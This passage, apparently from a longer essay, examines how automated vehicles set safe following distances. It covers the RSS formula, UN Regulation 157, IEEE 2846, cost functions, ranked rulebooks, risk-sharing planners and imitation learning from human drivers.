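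A higher assured braking figure allows a shorter minimum gap but requires harder braking when that gap becomes unsafe. A car with a figure of 8 m/s² can follow at 19 metres, but it must then brake at 8 m/s² or more. A driver behind who takes 1.6 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² would need a gap of 67 metres to be sure of stopping in time, which is more than the two-second rule provides. A car with a figure of 4 m/s² must keep a longer gap but can respond with much gentler braking.

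When another car cuts into the gap, it creates the danger, and RSS puts the main duty on its driver rather than on the follower. The follower must still try to get out of the situation if it can do so without causing another crash. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* calls for moderate braking in this case, so that the dangerous situation doesn't last.

### Where the caution lies

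The formula covers only the physics of two cars stopping, so two engineers can both apply it correctly and still get gaps that differ by a factor of four if their assumptions differ. The rows below all describe two cars at 30 m/s. Except where stated, each row uses the values of the middle case above: a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader.

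| Assumption | Minimum gap | Headway |
|---|---|---|
| Follower promises 8 m/s² | 19 m | 0.6 s |
| Follower never accelerating when the leader brakes | 34 m | 1.1 s |
| Middle case | 39 m | 1.3 s |
| Leader can brake at 10 m/s² | 50 m | 1.7 s |
| Follower reacts in 1 second | 60 m | 2.0 s |
| Wet road: follower promises 3 m/s², leader brakes at 4 | 63 m | 2.1 s |
| Follower promises 4 m/s² | 79 m | 2.6 s |
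| Leader could stop instantly | 95 m | 3.2 s |
| Follower on a wet patch (3 m/s²), leader on a dry one | 119 m | 4.0 s |

The two rules in the Highway Code are also special cases. With equal brakes and no acceleration, the braking terms cancel, so the two-second rule is right for a driver who takes two seconds to react. Setting B to infinity, which allows for the leader stopping instantly, gives the stopping-distance rule. The two rules differ in how much they let a driver rely on the car ahead, so an examiner who has to choose between them is choosing a value for B.

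Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high value of B covers more of the things a leader might do but makes the car extremely defensive, and that an infinite value would prevent normal traffic. They argue that regulators should set the values, with different ones for people and machines and for wet, icy or snowy roads. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which expresses the rules in a logic of obligation and permission, similarly describes the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

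The formula improves on a fixed headway by taking account of the leader's speed. Suppose a car doing 35 m/s moves in ahead of a follower doing 30 m/s. In the middle case, the follower needs only 19 metres, since the leader is pulling away and would take longer to stop. If the leader is doing 20 m/s, the follower needs 70 metres. A two-second rule would require 60 metres in both situations. The formula suits a cautious disposition better because its margin grows with the danger, without a separate rule for each case. But the margin doesn't grow in the rain unless a person or another part of the software changes b and B.

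### Fitting the numbers to human driving

One way to choose the values is to take them from drivers. Naturalistic driving studies record ordinary journeys in people's own or borrowed cars, fitted with instruments, without telling anyone how to drive. Researchers then calibrate a model by searching for the parameters that make its output match the recordings as closely as possible. *Modeling car-following behavior on urban expressways in Shanghai* (2018) describes this procedure for car-following models in general. The search is commonly run by an algorithm, such as a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best sets of values found so far. Researchers have since calibrated RSS on naturalistic car-following data too, in work that *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) cites.

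Calibration makes more sense for an ordinary car-following model than for RSS. An ordinary model predicts the gap a driver will keep, so a recording can show whether it was right. RSS gives the smallest gap a driver ought to keep, so drivers can stay well above it or fall below it without contradicting it.

The formula can still show what drivers are relying on. For a driver who reacts in 1.6 seconds, brakes at 6 m/s² and isn't accelerating, it gives the hardest the leader could brake from 30 m/s without being hit. That limit is 4.7 m/s² at the German fine threshold of 0.9 seconds, 6.1 at the average headway in a full motorway lane (about 1.65 seconds), and 7.1 at two seconds. At three seconds it is 13.6, which is more than ordinary cars can manage. Most drivers in a full lane are therefore counting on the leader not to make an emergency stop, which it almost never does.

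If engineers set B by fitting it to these gaps, they would copy that reliance into the software. They could instead measure how hard lead vehicles brake, but everyday recordings contain few emergency stops, so the hardest braking in a sample will usually be gentler than the hardest on the road. Longer studies would tend to record harder stops, so the value of B would depend partly on how long the study ran.

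Researchers also can't work out the four parameters from gaps alone. A minimum of 60 metres at 30 m/s could come from a two-second reaction time with equal brakes, or from a one-second reaction time with the braking figures of the middle case. To tell these apart, they need recordings of how people respond when the leader brakes. Naturalistic data seem most useful for estimating the parameter *a* (how hard cars accelerate in traffic) and for finding out how often ordinary drivers follow more closely than a proposed minimum.

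### Declaring the assumptions

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) took a different approach in its standard 2846, published in 2022, which concerns the assumptions developers make about other people on the road. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of someone who might jump into the road at any moment. A car that allowed for this everywhere could hardly move, so its developers have to decide which behaviour is reasonably foreseeable.

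The standard lists a minimum set of such assumptions for developers to consider when they build a safety model. It also describes attributes that safety models share and methods for checking whether a given model accounts for the minimum set. In car following, the central assumption is how hard the vehicle ahead may brake. A developer using RSS or another formula would have to set a bound on that braking and be able to defend it.

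A company that follows the standard still has to choose the numbers. According to IEEE (2022), a literature review on how road users move accompanied the standard. A recommended practice, IEEE (2024), offers ways to find values for each assumption, update them as a situation unfolds, and validate them by examining how the safety model then behaves. One company could therefore choose 7 m/s² for the leader's braking and another 9 m/s². At 30 m/s, in the middle case, the higher figure raises the minimum gap from 31 to 45 metres. An outsider who knows both figures can at least ask each company for its reasons, which is harder when the caution is spread through a neural network.

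RSS directly influenced standards in China. Mobileye lists a 2019 Chinese industry standard that uses RSS to define minimum safe distance, dangerous situations and the proper response. In the IEEE group, Jack Weast of Intel, which owned Mobileye, was chair until 2022, but people from Waymo and Uber then took over as acting chair and secretary.

### The distances in UN Regulation 157

An older regulation, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), does give distances. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a vehicle in its lane on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. A driver must be ready to take over when the system signals. The original version, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), applied only to passenger cars at up to 60 km/h. The version in force since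 January 2023 allows speeds up to 130 km/h and includes lorries and buses.

At speeds up to 60 km/h, the minimum distance is the car's speed multiplied by a time gap that the regulation sets:

| Speed | Cars and vans: time gap | Cars and vans: distance | Lorries and buses: time gap | Lorries and buses: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 km/h | 1.0 s | 2.0 m | 1.2 s | 2.4 m |
| 10 km/h | 1.1 s | 3.1 m | 1.4 s | 3.9 m |
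| 20 km/h | 1.2 s | 6.7 m | 1.6 s | 8.9 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.3 s | 10.8 m | 1.8 s | 15.0 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s | 15.6 m | 2.0 s | 22.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 2.2 s | 30.6 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s | 26.7 m | 2.4 s | 40.0 m |

Manufacturers interpolate between the rows, and the distance never falls below 2 metres for cars and vans or 2.4 metres for heavier vehicles. If another car cuts in, the system must restore the distance at the next opportunity, without braking harshly except in an emergency.

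The time gap grows with speed, as it does in RSS. The regulation doesn't give a reaction time or braking rate to justify its distances, but RSS can be used to work out what they assume. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² during that time and a leader braking at 8 m/s², the 26.7 metres at 60 km/h are enough for a car that can reliably brake at about 4.4 m/s². The 40 metres for heavy vehicles are enough for one that can reliably brake at about 3.2 m/s². Both rates are easy to achieve on a dry road, so the table is fairly cautious in good weather.

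The table's minimum distance is less cautious on a wet road, because it doesn't change with the weather. If the follower could brake at only 4 m/s² and the leader still had good grip, the follower would need 30 metres. Other clauses of the regulation deal with this by requiring the system to adapt its speed to the weather and to avoid hitting a leader that brakes with its full performance, unless that leader has just cut in too close. A car that kept exactly to the table could still break the regulation.

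The table ends at 60 km/h. Above that speed, the car must comply with the minimum following distances of the country it is in. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), the working group on higher speeds wanted the distances to be "in line with traffic rules". Those rules vary a great deal. France requires at least two seconds, according to a survey of national rules by CEDR, the European road authorities' association. Austria requires enough room to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, but oesterreich.gv.at's *Safety distance* gives figures only for penalties, which include an offence on the driver's record for a gap between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds.

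Like the German fine threshold, such penalties don't establish what distance is safe. Above 60 km/h, the system must still avoid hitting the vehicle ahead if it brakes, so RSS or a similar model is useful in countries that require a safe distance without specifying one.

### Hills, ice and unknown brakes

The calculation is only as good as its inputs. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what happens when a real car has to supply them. Intel funded the research and employed Weast, so the criticism comes from people who wanted RSS to succeed.

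Their first finding is that the formula can give too small a gap when the follower brakes harder than the leader. The proof assumes that the leader brakes harder, and when it doesn't, the two vehicles can collide while both are still moving. Suppose a car doing 30 m/s, with assured braking of 8 m/s², comes up behind a lorry doing 25 m/s that can brake at only 4 m/s². With the other values as before, the formula gives a minimum gap of zero, because the car would stop well short of where the lorry stops. But the car would hit the lorry before either stopped unless it started at least 11 metres back. Koopman and colleagues fix this by adding a second equation for such cases, which finds the moment when the two speeds are equal and requires the follower to be behind the leader then too. For common situations, they confirm the original formula.

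Road conditions are harder to account for. A tyre's maximum grip depends on the rubber, the surface and the weight pressing down. A slope reduces that weight slightly, and gravity also pulls the car downhill. On a descent of one in ten, gravity takes about 1 m/s² from each car's braking, which raises the minimum distance in the middle case from 39 metres to 47, or to 55 if the car ahead has already reached level ground. Bends also leave less grip for braking, because the tyres have to turn the car while they slow it.

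Neither car's braking ability is known exactly. The leader may have better tyres than its manufacturer fitted, or a driver who can press the brake pedal harder than expected. The follower's brakes may be hot, worn or wet from a puddle. In snow, the leader may brake on a cleared wheel track while the follower, a little to one side, is on ice. The last row of the earlier table shows how much following distance such a mismatch adds even in the rain. For a follower on ice and a leader on a good surface, both at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate a minimum following distance of more than half a kilometre.

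A car that always allowed for the worst of these conditions would be too cautious to be useful on a summer afternoon, but if it used typical values, its proof would not hold on the days when it matters most. The researchers also reject putting probabilities into the formula, which gives up most of the benefit of a proof, and picking a "worst" value that is only usually the worst, which hides the uncertainty without reducing it.

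Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already said that the values could change with the road surface. Koopman and colleagues turn this into a method by dividing the conditions a car may meet into small regions, each with its own limits on friction, slope and braking, and calculating a minimum distance for each. Software then decides which region applies. It can use indirect evidence. For example, if temperatures are freezing after rain, it can choose the region for icy roads before the car detects any ice, so the car could slow down before a bridge. Until engineers have studied a condition closely, the car uses a large, cautious region.

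The researchers acknowledge that this may look like moving the uncertainty from one place to another. I think it does, but the move is still worth making. The proof holds within a region, so the remaining question is whether the car has picked the right one. Engineers can test that by driving on ice and checking when the software detects it, but they cannot test a single worst-case distance in the same way. The method does leave the most important part of caution outside the proof. How much evidence of ice should make a car double its distance is a judgement about risk, and Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of switching to future work. Others have proposed extensions to RSS, including PURSS, which is meant to allow for uncertain perception.

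### Blame and harm

RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash, so even perfect measurements would not guarantee that the car is never in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that no car can avoid every crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the cars around it drive into it. The only way to avoid such situations is to stay in the car park. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) agrees that a single vehicle cannot achieve absolute safety and adopts the same aim as RSS.

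That is a good argument against promising zero crashes, but a weaker one for measuring safety by blame, because a car can often reduce the harm from crashes that would be someone else's fault.

In car following, a car that keeps the required distance can still hit the car ahead, without being held responsible, if the leader brakes harder than the assumed maximum, B. Suppose a car follows at the middle case's 39 metres, which assumes that no leader brakes harder than 8 m/s². The driver ahead sees a person on the road and brakes at 10 m/s². In the worst case the rule allows for, the follower hits the stationary car at about 42 km/h. Under RSS, the leader was not supposed to brake harder than B once the gap was unsafe. Mobileye assigns responsibility to whoever failed to respond properly, so the driver who stopped for the person is responsible for the crash.

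Few people would accept that verdict. Mobileye maintains that the model will never clear an automated vehicle that a human would blame, but this example shows that the claim depends on B being at least as high as the hardest braking real cars can achieve. Lowering B shortens the required gap and shifts responsibility to the people in front.

The people behind get even less from the rule. A leading car may brake for no good reason, as long as it brakes no harder than B, and if the car behind was too close, that car is at fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had a technical reason for this. If a car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, that duty could contradict its duty to brake for the car in front. Keeping the duties one-directional lets the software check each neighbouring car separately and obey the strictest limit. This makes the proof manageable, but it leaves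 some of the people affected by the following distance out of the calculation.

The best reply is the fifth rule of RSS, which requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, even when someone else is at fault. Regulation 157 imposes a similar duty and also forbids the system to pose unreasonable risks to its occupants or anyone else. The regulation's guidance uses models of a careful driver to determine which crashes are preventable. These duties reduce harm, but the RSS rule applies only once the situation is dangerous, and by then the car may be too close to do anything useful. In the example, another 11 metres of distance at the start would have prevented the crash.

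Mobileye's forecast has the same limitation. The company expects cars that follow RSS to be responsible for accidents at a thousandth of the rate of human drivers. A car could meet that target and still be hit by other drivers, or hit a vehicle ahead that braked harder than expected. The forecast therefore doesn't give the total accident rate, which passengers would want to know.

The formula also has no term for how badly anyone would be hurt. It requires the same gap behind a motorcycle and a family car if they can brake equally hard, and a smaller one behind a lorry with poor brakes. RSS can still serve as a minimum. A planner can keep a longer distance behind a motorcyclist if it weighs distance against other factors and penalises closeness more heavily where a collision would do more damage.

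## Weighing caution against progress and comfort

A minimum distance limits how close a car may get, but it doesn't determine how far back the car should drive when it has room to choose. A longer gap is safer, but it adds travel time and makes cut-ins more likely, and passengers get a rough ride if the car restores the gap abruptly after each cut-in. Engineers can balance these concerns by giving the car a target headway, by penalising risk alongside delay and discomfort, or by setting limits and ranked rules that the car may not break to save time. A planner can combine all three methods.

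### A target headway

A widely used equation for holding a headway is the Intelligent Driver Model. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing set it out in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, where they used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It calculates the follower's acceleration from its speed v, the leader's speed u and the gap s:

acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

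Here v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, and a is the acceleration from a standstill. The first two terms in the bracket pull the car towards v₀, less strongly as it gets near. The last term holds the car back, and it grows as the actual gap shrinks relative to the desired gap, s*:

s* = s₀ + vT + v(v − u)/(2√(ab))

In this second formula, s₀ is the gap in stationary traffic, T is the desired headway and b is a comfortable rate of braking. The last term lengthens the desired gap when the follower is catching up with the leader.

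The headway the car ends up with is longer than T. Once both cars travel at the same speed, the pull towards v₀ and the push from the leader must cancel out, which happens at a gap of

(s₀ + vT)/√(1 − (v/v₀)⁴)

The table uses the researchers' desired speed of 120 km/h and assumes a standstill gap of 2 metres.

| Speed of both cars | Steady gap, T = 1 s | Actual headway | Steady gap, T = 2 s | Actual headway |
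|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 12 m | 1.2 s | 22 m | 2.2 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 24 m | 1.2 s | 45 m | 2.3 s |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 33 m | 1.3 s | 63 m | 2.5 s |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 55 m | 1.8 s | 106 m | 3.5 s |

At 108 km/h, the car is nearly at its desired speed, so even a distant leader holds it back. A one-second headway setting then produces the 1.8-second gap that German learners are taught, and a two-second setting produces a gap longer than the three-second rule requires. If the desired speed rises to 140 km/h, the gap at the two-second setting shrinks from 106 metres to 77, even though the setting hasn't changed. A tester who wants to know how cautious such a car is should measure the gap on the road, because the value of T in the code only partly determines it.

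T also has little influence on how early the car brakes. Suppose the car is doing 30 m/s and comes up behind one doing 20 m/s. With the researchers' values for a (0.73 m/s²) and b (1.67 m/s²), the closing term adds 136 metres to the desired gap, which comes to 168 metres with a one-second headway and 198 metres with a two-second headway. Doubling the headway therefore lengthens the desired gap by less than a fifth. Halving b would add 56 metres. Treiber and colleagues describe braking with a higher b as less anticipative and less defensive. An engineer who wants a cautious disposition as well as a long headway therefore has to choose b carefully.

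For a stationary obstacle, the model brakes at roughly the square of the deceleration needed to stop in time, divided by b. A car travelling at 30 m/s with 200 metres to spare needs 2.25 m/s² but brakes at about 3, which reduces the braking it needs later. With 400 metres to spare, it needs 1.1 m/s² and brakes at only 0.8. The model is described as collision-free, but this assumes the car can brake harder than any real car can. If the obstacle appeared 60 metres ahead, the formula would give a deceleration of more than 30 m/s², several times what ordinary tyres can deliver, so a car using it still needs a separate minimum distance.

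A target headway is easy to set and explain, but it doesn't account for what the car gives up by keeping it. That loss can be large. Treiber and colleagues created bottlenecks in simulation just by raising the target headway, T, on one stretch of road.

### A price on risk

A cost function weighs losses against gains. Gerdes and Thornton (2016) illustrate this with steering in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*. One term penalises distance from the intended path, and another penalises changes in the steering angle. A heavier weight on steering changes gives a smoother ride that strays a little from the path, while a lighter one makes the car follow the path closely with sharper movements. They compare this to consequentialism, which judges an act by its results. The weights can also suit the vehicle's job, so that a taxi puts more weight on comfort and an ambulance keeps a wider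 margin around other people.

A simple constructed example does the same for headway. Let each second of headway T cost an amount c in lost progress, and let the risk of hitting the leader fall exponentially as the headway grows. The planner then looks for the headway that minimises

cT + k·exp(−T/τ)

where k is the weight on risk and τ sets how quickly the risk falls. With τ at 0.5 seconds, each extra half-second of headway cuts the risk to 37 per cent of what it was. The total is lowest where a little more headway would cost exactly as much as the risk it removes, which gives

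T* = τ·ln(k/(cτ))

A headway of 1.5 seconds requires a risk weight of about 10 times c, 2 seconds requires about 27 times c, and 3 seconds requires about 200 times c. Because headway grows with the logarithm of the risk weight, doubling the weight adds only a third of a second. Engineers who disagree greatly about the importance of risk could therefore build cars with similar headways.

Only the ratio of k to c matters, since multiplying both by ten leaves the headway unchanged. That ratio is an exchange rate between risk and delay, and it can be stated in money once both have units. Goodall cites a value of $13.30 an hour for travel time. If an extra second of headway makes each journey a second longer, and a two-second headway leaves a one in 500 million chance per journey of a fatal crash into the leader (a figure chosen only for illustration), then keeping a two-second headway implies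 a value of about $920,000 for preventing a death. A 1.5-second headway implies about $340,000. The official value that Goodall cites, $9.4 million, would require a headway of 3.2 seconds.

Even if engineers settled on 1.5 seconds because test passengers liked it, and never discussed what a life is worth, their car would still trade risk for time at that rate. Inferring a price from their choice may read too much into it, since they may have been worried about cut-ins, a further drawback of longer headways that would raise the implied price. The price also depends on the real risk. If that were a tenth of the figure assumed here, the same headway would imply a price ten times as high. The headway still implies a price, but working it out requires estimates of the risk and the other drawbacks, which is a reason for companies to make them.

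A regulator would learn very little from the weights. If the risk term were k/T instead of an exponential, increasing the headway from 1.5 to 2.0 seconds would need a weight only 1.8 times as large. Two companies could report very different risk weights and build cars that follow at the same distance. The headway and the implied price of a death are easier to compare.

Comfort matters most when the gap has to change. Suppose a car cuts into the middle of a 60-metre gap at 30 m/s, leaving the follower 30 metres behind it. Restoring the 60-metre gap delays the follower by one second, however it slows down. This takes half a minute if the follower drives 1 m/s slower than the leader, or about ten seconds at 3 m/s slower. The choice is therefore between a gentler ride, which also suits the driver behind, and less time spent too close.

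A cost function also has to specify whose harm it counts. Gerdes and Thornton point out that a car designed mainly to protect its occupants may do little to protect pedestrians, while one that minimises harm to everybody may sacrifice its owner. Counting harm precisely can also penalise people for protecting themselves. In an example they borrow from Goodall, a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists hits the one wearing a helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive. Similarly, a planner that scored injuries this finely might follow a car with good crash protection more closely, which would remove some of the safety that car's owner had paid for. Gerdes and Thornton doubt that such detailed calculations are worth much, because sensors often can't classify objects with certainty.

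### Limits that progress cannot override

A car guided only by a cost function will give up safety whenever the penalty for delay is high enough. If that penalty triples at rush hour, the best headway in the constructed example falls from 2.0 seconds to 1.45. A constraint, such as the safe-distance rule, limits this trade because the planner considers only manoeuvres that satisfy it. With the middle-case minimum of 39 metres at 30 m/s, the car can weigh delay against risk only at headways of at least 1.3 seconds. Whoever set that minimum also traded risk against delay, but the car doesn't change the minimum when traffic is heavy.

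Gerdes and Thornton liken constraints to deontological ethics, which judges an act by whether it follows the right rules. They also favour constraints because the alternative, weighting a collision perhaps a million times as heavily as a sharp turn of the wheel, can make the calculation unstable and produce rapidly changing or extreme commands. They propose constraints against collisions that give priority to pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects. The car would have to recognise these categories but would not have to predict injuries.

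They would treat traffic laws as costs, because human drivers do. People cross a double line to get round a parked van, and few expect a ticket for going slightly over the speed limit. In one of their simulations, a car with strict constraints on crossing lane boundaries stayed stopped behind an obstacle. When they relaxed those constraints, the car drove round it.

Applied to car following, this division would make not hitting the leader an absolute rule but let the car trade away the Highway Code's two-second gap. That would fit poorly with the British draft principles, which expect vehicles to follow the Code. Someone would still have to decide how hard the car should assume the leader might brake.

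Constraints cause trouble when no manoeuvre can satisfy them. If a car cuts in and leaves a gap of 30 metres where the minimum is 39, the follower can't restore the missing nine metres instantly, so the planner has no permitted option. Engineers usually handle this with a soft constraint, which allows a shortfall but penalises it heavily. Gerdes and Thornton describe the result as a hybrid, in which the car follows its rules until they conflict and then weighs the consequences. Engineers still have to choose the size of the penalty, which helps determine how hard the car brakes after a cut-in, but it affects only cases where the rule has already failed.

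### Ranked rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method behind the vehicles of nuTonomy, the self-driving car company where they worked. The method forbids no manoeuvre outright, so the planner can still pick the least bad outcome when every outcome is bad. Each rule in a rulebook gives a possible outcome a score for how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a rule against harm might count the energy transferred to human bodies. The rules are ranked, and if no two share a rank, the planner compares outcomes on the highest rule first and uses the next one only to break a tie.

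The order of the rules changes how the car drives. In one experiment, the car had to pass a stationary vehicle. It crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room when clearance ranked above lane keeping, but stayed in its lane and passed too closely when the ranking was reversed.

A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked. A regulator could publish the most important rankings and let manufacturers settle the rest, as long as they rank any new rules below the existing ones. The company's software used about 15 rules. The researchers estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. They wanted national or global regulation, not engineers, to set the rankings on safety and liability after an informed public debate.

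Ranking rules strictly can make a following car brake too hard, because the higher rule completely overrides the lower one when they conflict. Suppose a rulebook ranks keeping the minimum gap above braking gently, and a cut-in leaves the car nine metres short. Falling back nine metres takes three seconds of braking at 2 m/s², or 1.7 seconds at 6 m/s². (The real times would be shorter, because the required gap shrinks as the car slows.) Since harder braking ends the violation sooner, the car brakes sharply after every cut-in, even when it is only a metre short. UN Regulation 157 instead requires the car to restore the distance without harsh braking except in an emergency.

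A collision rule at the top could cause a worse problem if it scored the probability of a crash. A longer gap would nearly always score slightly better, so there would hardly ever be a tie. The car would keep dropping back, and the rule about progress would have no effect.

Engineers can avoid this by scoring small risks or shortfalls as zero, or by giving two rules the same rank and adding their scores with weights. Censi and colleagues used weights for a lane change near a junction, where a single constant set the balance between turning gently and changing lanes early enough. With either method, engineers must again judge how much risk to accept for how much comfort or progress. But the weights can't override a higher-ranked rule, so a mistake in weighing comfort against lane position can't cause the car to accept a crash.

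Another of their experiments shows how much the top ranks matter. Two vehicles appeared about 12 metres in front of the car, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car was doing 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When collisions that would be the car's own fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and crashed at a higher speed into the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side. The ranking reduced the company's liability but made the crash harder. A similar rulebook for car following would rank running into the vehicle ahead as worse than being hit from behind. The car might then brake hard enough to make a crash from behind almost certain, in order to remove a slight chance of touching the vehicle ahead.

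### Sharing risk among road users

Some planners calculate the risk to each person nearby and consider how that risk is distributed among them. The best-known example, from the Technical University of Munich, is described in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022). It generates many possible paths and calculates each road user's risk on each one by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do. A statistical model of American crash records estimates that harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The model uses mass, speed, angle and point of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle, but leaves out age and gender.

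A selfish car can follow a motorcycle closely at little risk to itself because, in this model, the lighter vehicle's speed changes more in a collision. If a 1,500-kilogram car runs into the back of a 250-kilogram motorcycle while going 10 m/s faster, the motorcycle's speed changes by 8.6 m/s and the car's by only 1.4 m/s. If the same car runs into a 15-tonne lorry at the same relative speed, the car's speed changes by 9.1 m/s and the lorry's by 0.9 m/s.

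The planner rules out any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk. It might rule out overtaking a cyclist, for example, because it can wait behind. Among the remaining paths, it picks the one with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and progress. If every path exceeds the maximum, it considers only risk. A cut-in could briefly put a following car in this situation, making the planner ignore comfort and then consider it again. These switches may need some smoothing to avoid abrupt braking.

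The risk cost is itself a weighted sum of the average risk across all road users, the average difference in risk between pairs of them, and the greatest harm anyone might suffer, however unlikely. It subtracts an amount for people who are responsible for the danger they are in.

Each term is reasonable, but together they can give strange results. Suppose the car's occupant, a motorcyclist ahead and a driver behind would face risks of 1, 2 and 3 in a million on one path, and 3 in a million each on another. With equal weights, the first path scores 3.33, from an average risk of 2 and an average difference between people of 1.33. The second scores 3, from an average risk of 3 and no differences. If the other terms are the same for both paths, the planner chooses the second, although it is worse for two people and better for nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.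 Halving the weight on equality reverses the result here, but there is no general principle that makes half the right weight.

The term for the greatest harm is a particular problem in car following because a very short gap can make a crash less severe. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the leader brakes at 8 m/s², and the follower reacts after half a second but brakes at only 4 m/s². The follower hits the leader at a relative speed of about 5 m/s if the gap starts at 2 metres, but about 16 m/s if it starts at 30 metres, because the speed difference has longer to grow. A term that counts severity and ignores probability would therefore favour the shorter gap. The average-risk term should correct this, since a crash is much more likely at 2 metres, but only if its weight is large enough.

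The allowance for responsibility would also affect the people behind the automated car. Geisslinger and colleagues regard the driver behind as responsible for a rear-end collision, so if the automated car braked sharply and another car hit it, that driver's risk would be given less weight, though never zero. The safe-distance formula similarly favours the people in front. Responsibility is also hard for software to judge. The researchers mention the difference between a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly and one who is running for his life.

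They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car. They compared the planner with a selfish one that considered only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner put other road users at much lower risk than the selfish one did, especially pedestrians and cyclists, while the car's own risk was similar. This suggests that a car can protect other people without adding much risk for its occupants.

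The simulated crashes support this less clearly, because the total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of crashes, and both explanations are plausible. But the main result then depends on the planner's own risk estimates, which it was built to reduce.

Tolksdorf and colleagues mention an objection that the planner takes some of its ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other. They themselves criticize it for estimating everyone's risk from the automated car's point of view. Their own planner also estimates how well other people can predict what the car will do. In one merging scenario, it took a narrow gap between two vehicles when their drivers could predict its path well. When the drivers were less certain, it slowed down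 and joined behind both vehicles. People rarely watch the car behind them closely, so a planner of this kind might leave the vehicle ahead more room than one that used only the automated car's point of view.

Their results give only limited support for that idea. Of the 683 scenarios, 547 were at T-junctions and only 65 came from recorded highway traffic. On the highway, the planner that considered everyone's risk kept an average of 5.57 to 5.67 metres from the nearest vehicle, measured between centres and in any direction, compared with 5.60 for the one that considered only its own. The distance it travelled changed by less than one per cent, so considering other people hardly affected either progress or spacing there. The planner that considered only other people's risk averaged slightly less distance from the nearest vehicle, at 5.20 to 5.59 metres. Giving other people more weight evidently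 doesn't guarantee a longer gap, so engineers who want one should also specify it directly.

Counting everyone's risk equally determines how to weigh one person's safety against another's, but not how to weigh safety against progress. The planner of Tolksdorf and colleagues uses a separate weight for that, which the designer has to choose. Geisslinger and colleagues also leave their weights and the maximum acceptable risk open. They think all road users should agree on these values, but allow that countries or even individuals may want different ones. They propose to start by asking people what they prefer.

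## Learning caution from human drivers and their judgements

Engineers who set the weights in a cost function by hand are guessing how much delay people would accept for a longer gap. They could instead learn this from people, by recording how people drive or asking which of two drives they prefer. The two methods can give different results, because people don't always want a car to drive the way they do.

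### Copying what drivers do

Imitation is the most direct method. Engineers record what a driver faced at each moment, such as the two vehicles' speeds and the gap between them, and how the driver used the pedals and the wheel. They then train a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers, to give the same action in the same situation. A training program compares the network's output with the driver's action, adjusts the numbers to shrink the error, and repeats this across the whole recording. Engineers don't specify a headway, but if the drivers stayed two seconds behind the vehicle ahead, the network should stay about two seconds behind as well.

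Small errors can add up, though. If the network brakes slightly late, the gap becomes shorter than any the drivers kept, and the recording doesn't show what to do next. Drivers also respond to the same situation in different ways. Behind a slow lorry, some close up to overtake and others hang back, and a network that averages them keeps a middling gap that suits neither plan. In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on 20 random road layouts in a simulator. Plain imitation covered 51 per cent of the distance safely on average. Their own system, which has a separate input for driving style, covered 92 per cent.

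Engineers can limit the damage by having the network learn a distance and leaving the pedals to a conventional controller. Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023), in *MAVERIC*, did this. Their network summarises each person's style in three numbers and uses them, together with the speed of the vehicle ahead, to predict the following distance that person would keep. A controller much like adaptive cruise control then holds that distance, within safety limits. After ten minutes of someone's driving in a simulator, the system matched their average speed with 94 per cent accuracy but their headway with only 80 per cent, the lowest of the five figures reported. (The headway in question was the one at the moment of changing lanes.)

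A driver's headway may be hard to copy because it varies within a drive. In another simulator study, *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), the time gap drivers seemed to want varied more between episodes of a single drive than between drivers. They also kept longer gaps behind lorries, mainly because they closed up less often. A system that learns a single headway for each driver would average out differences that a careful follower should keep.

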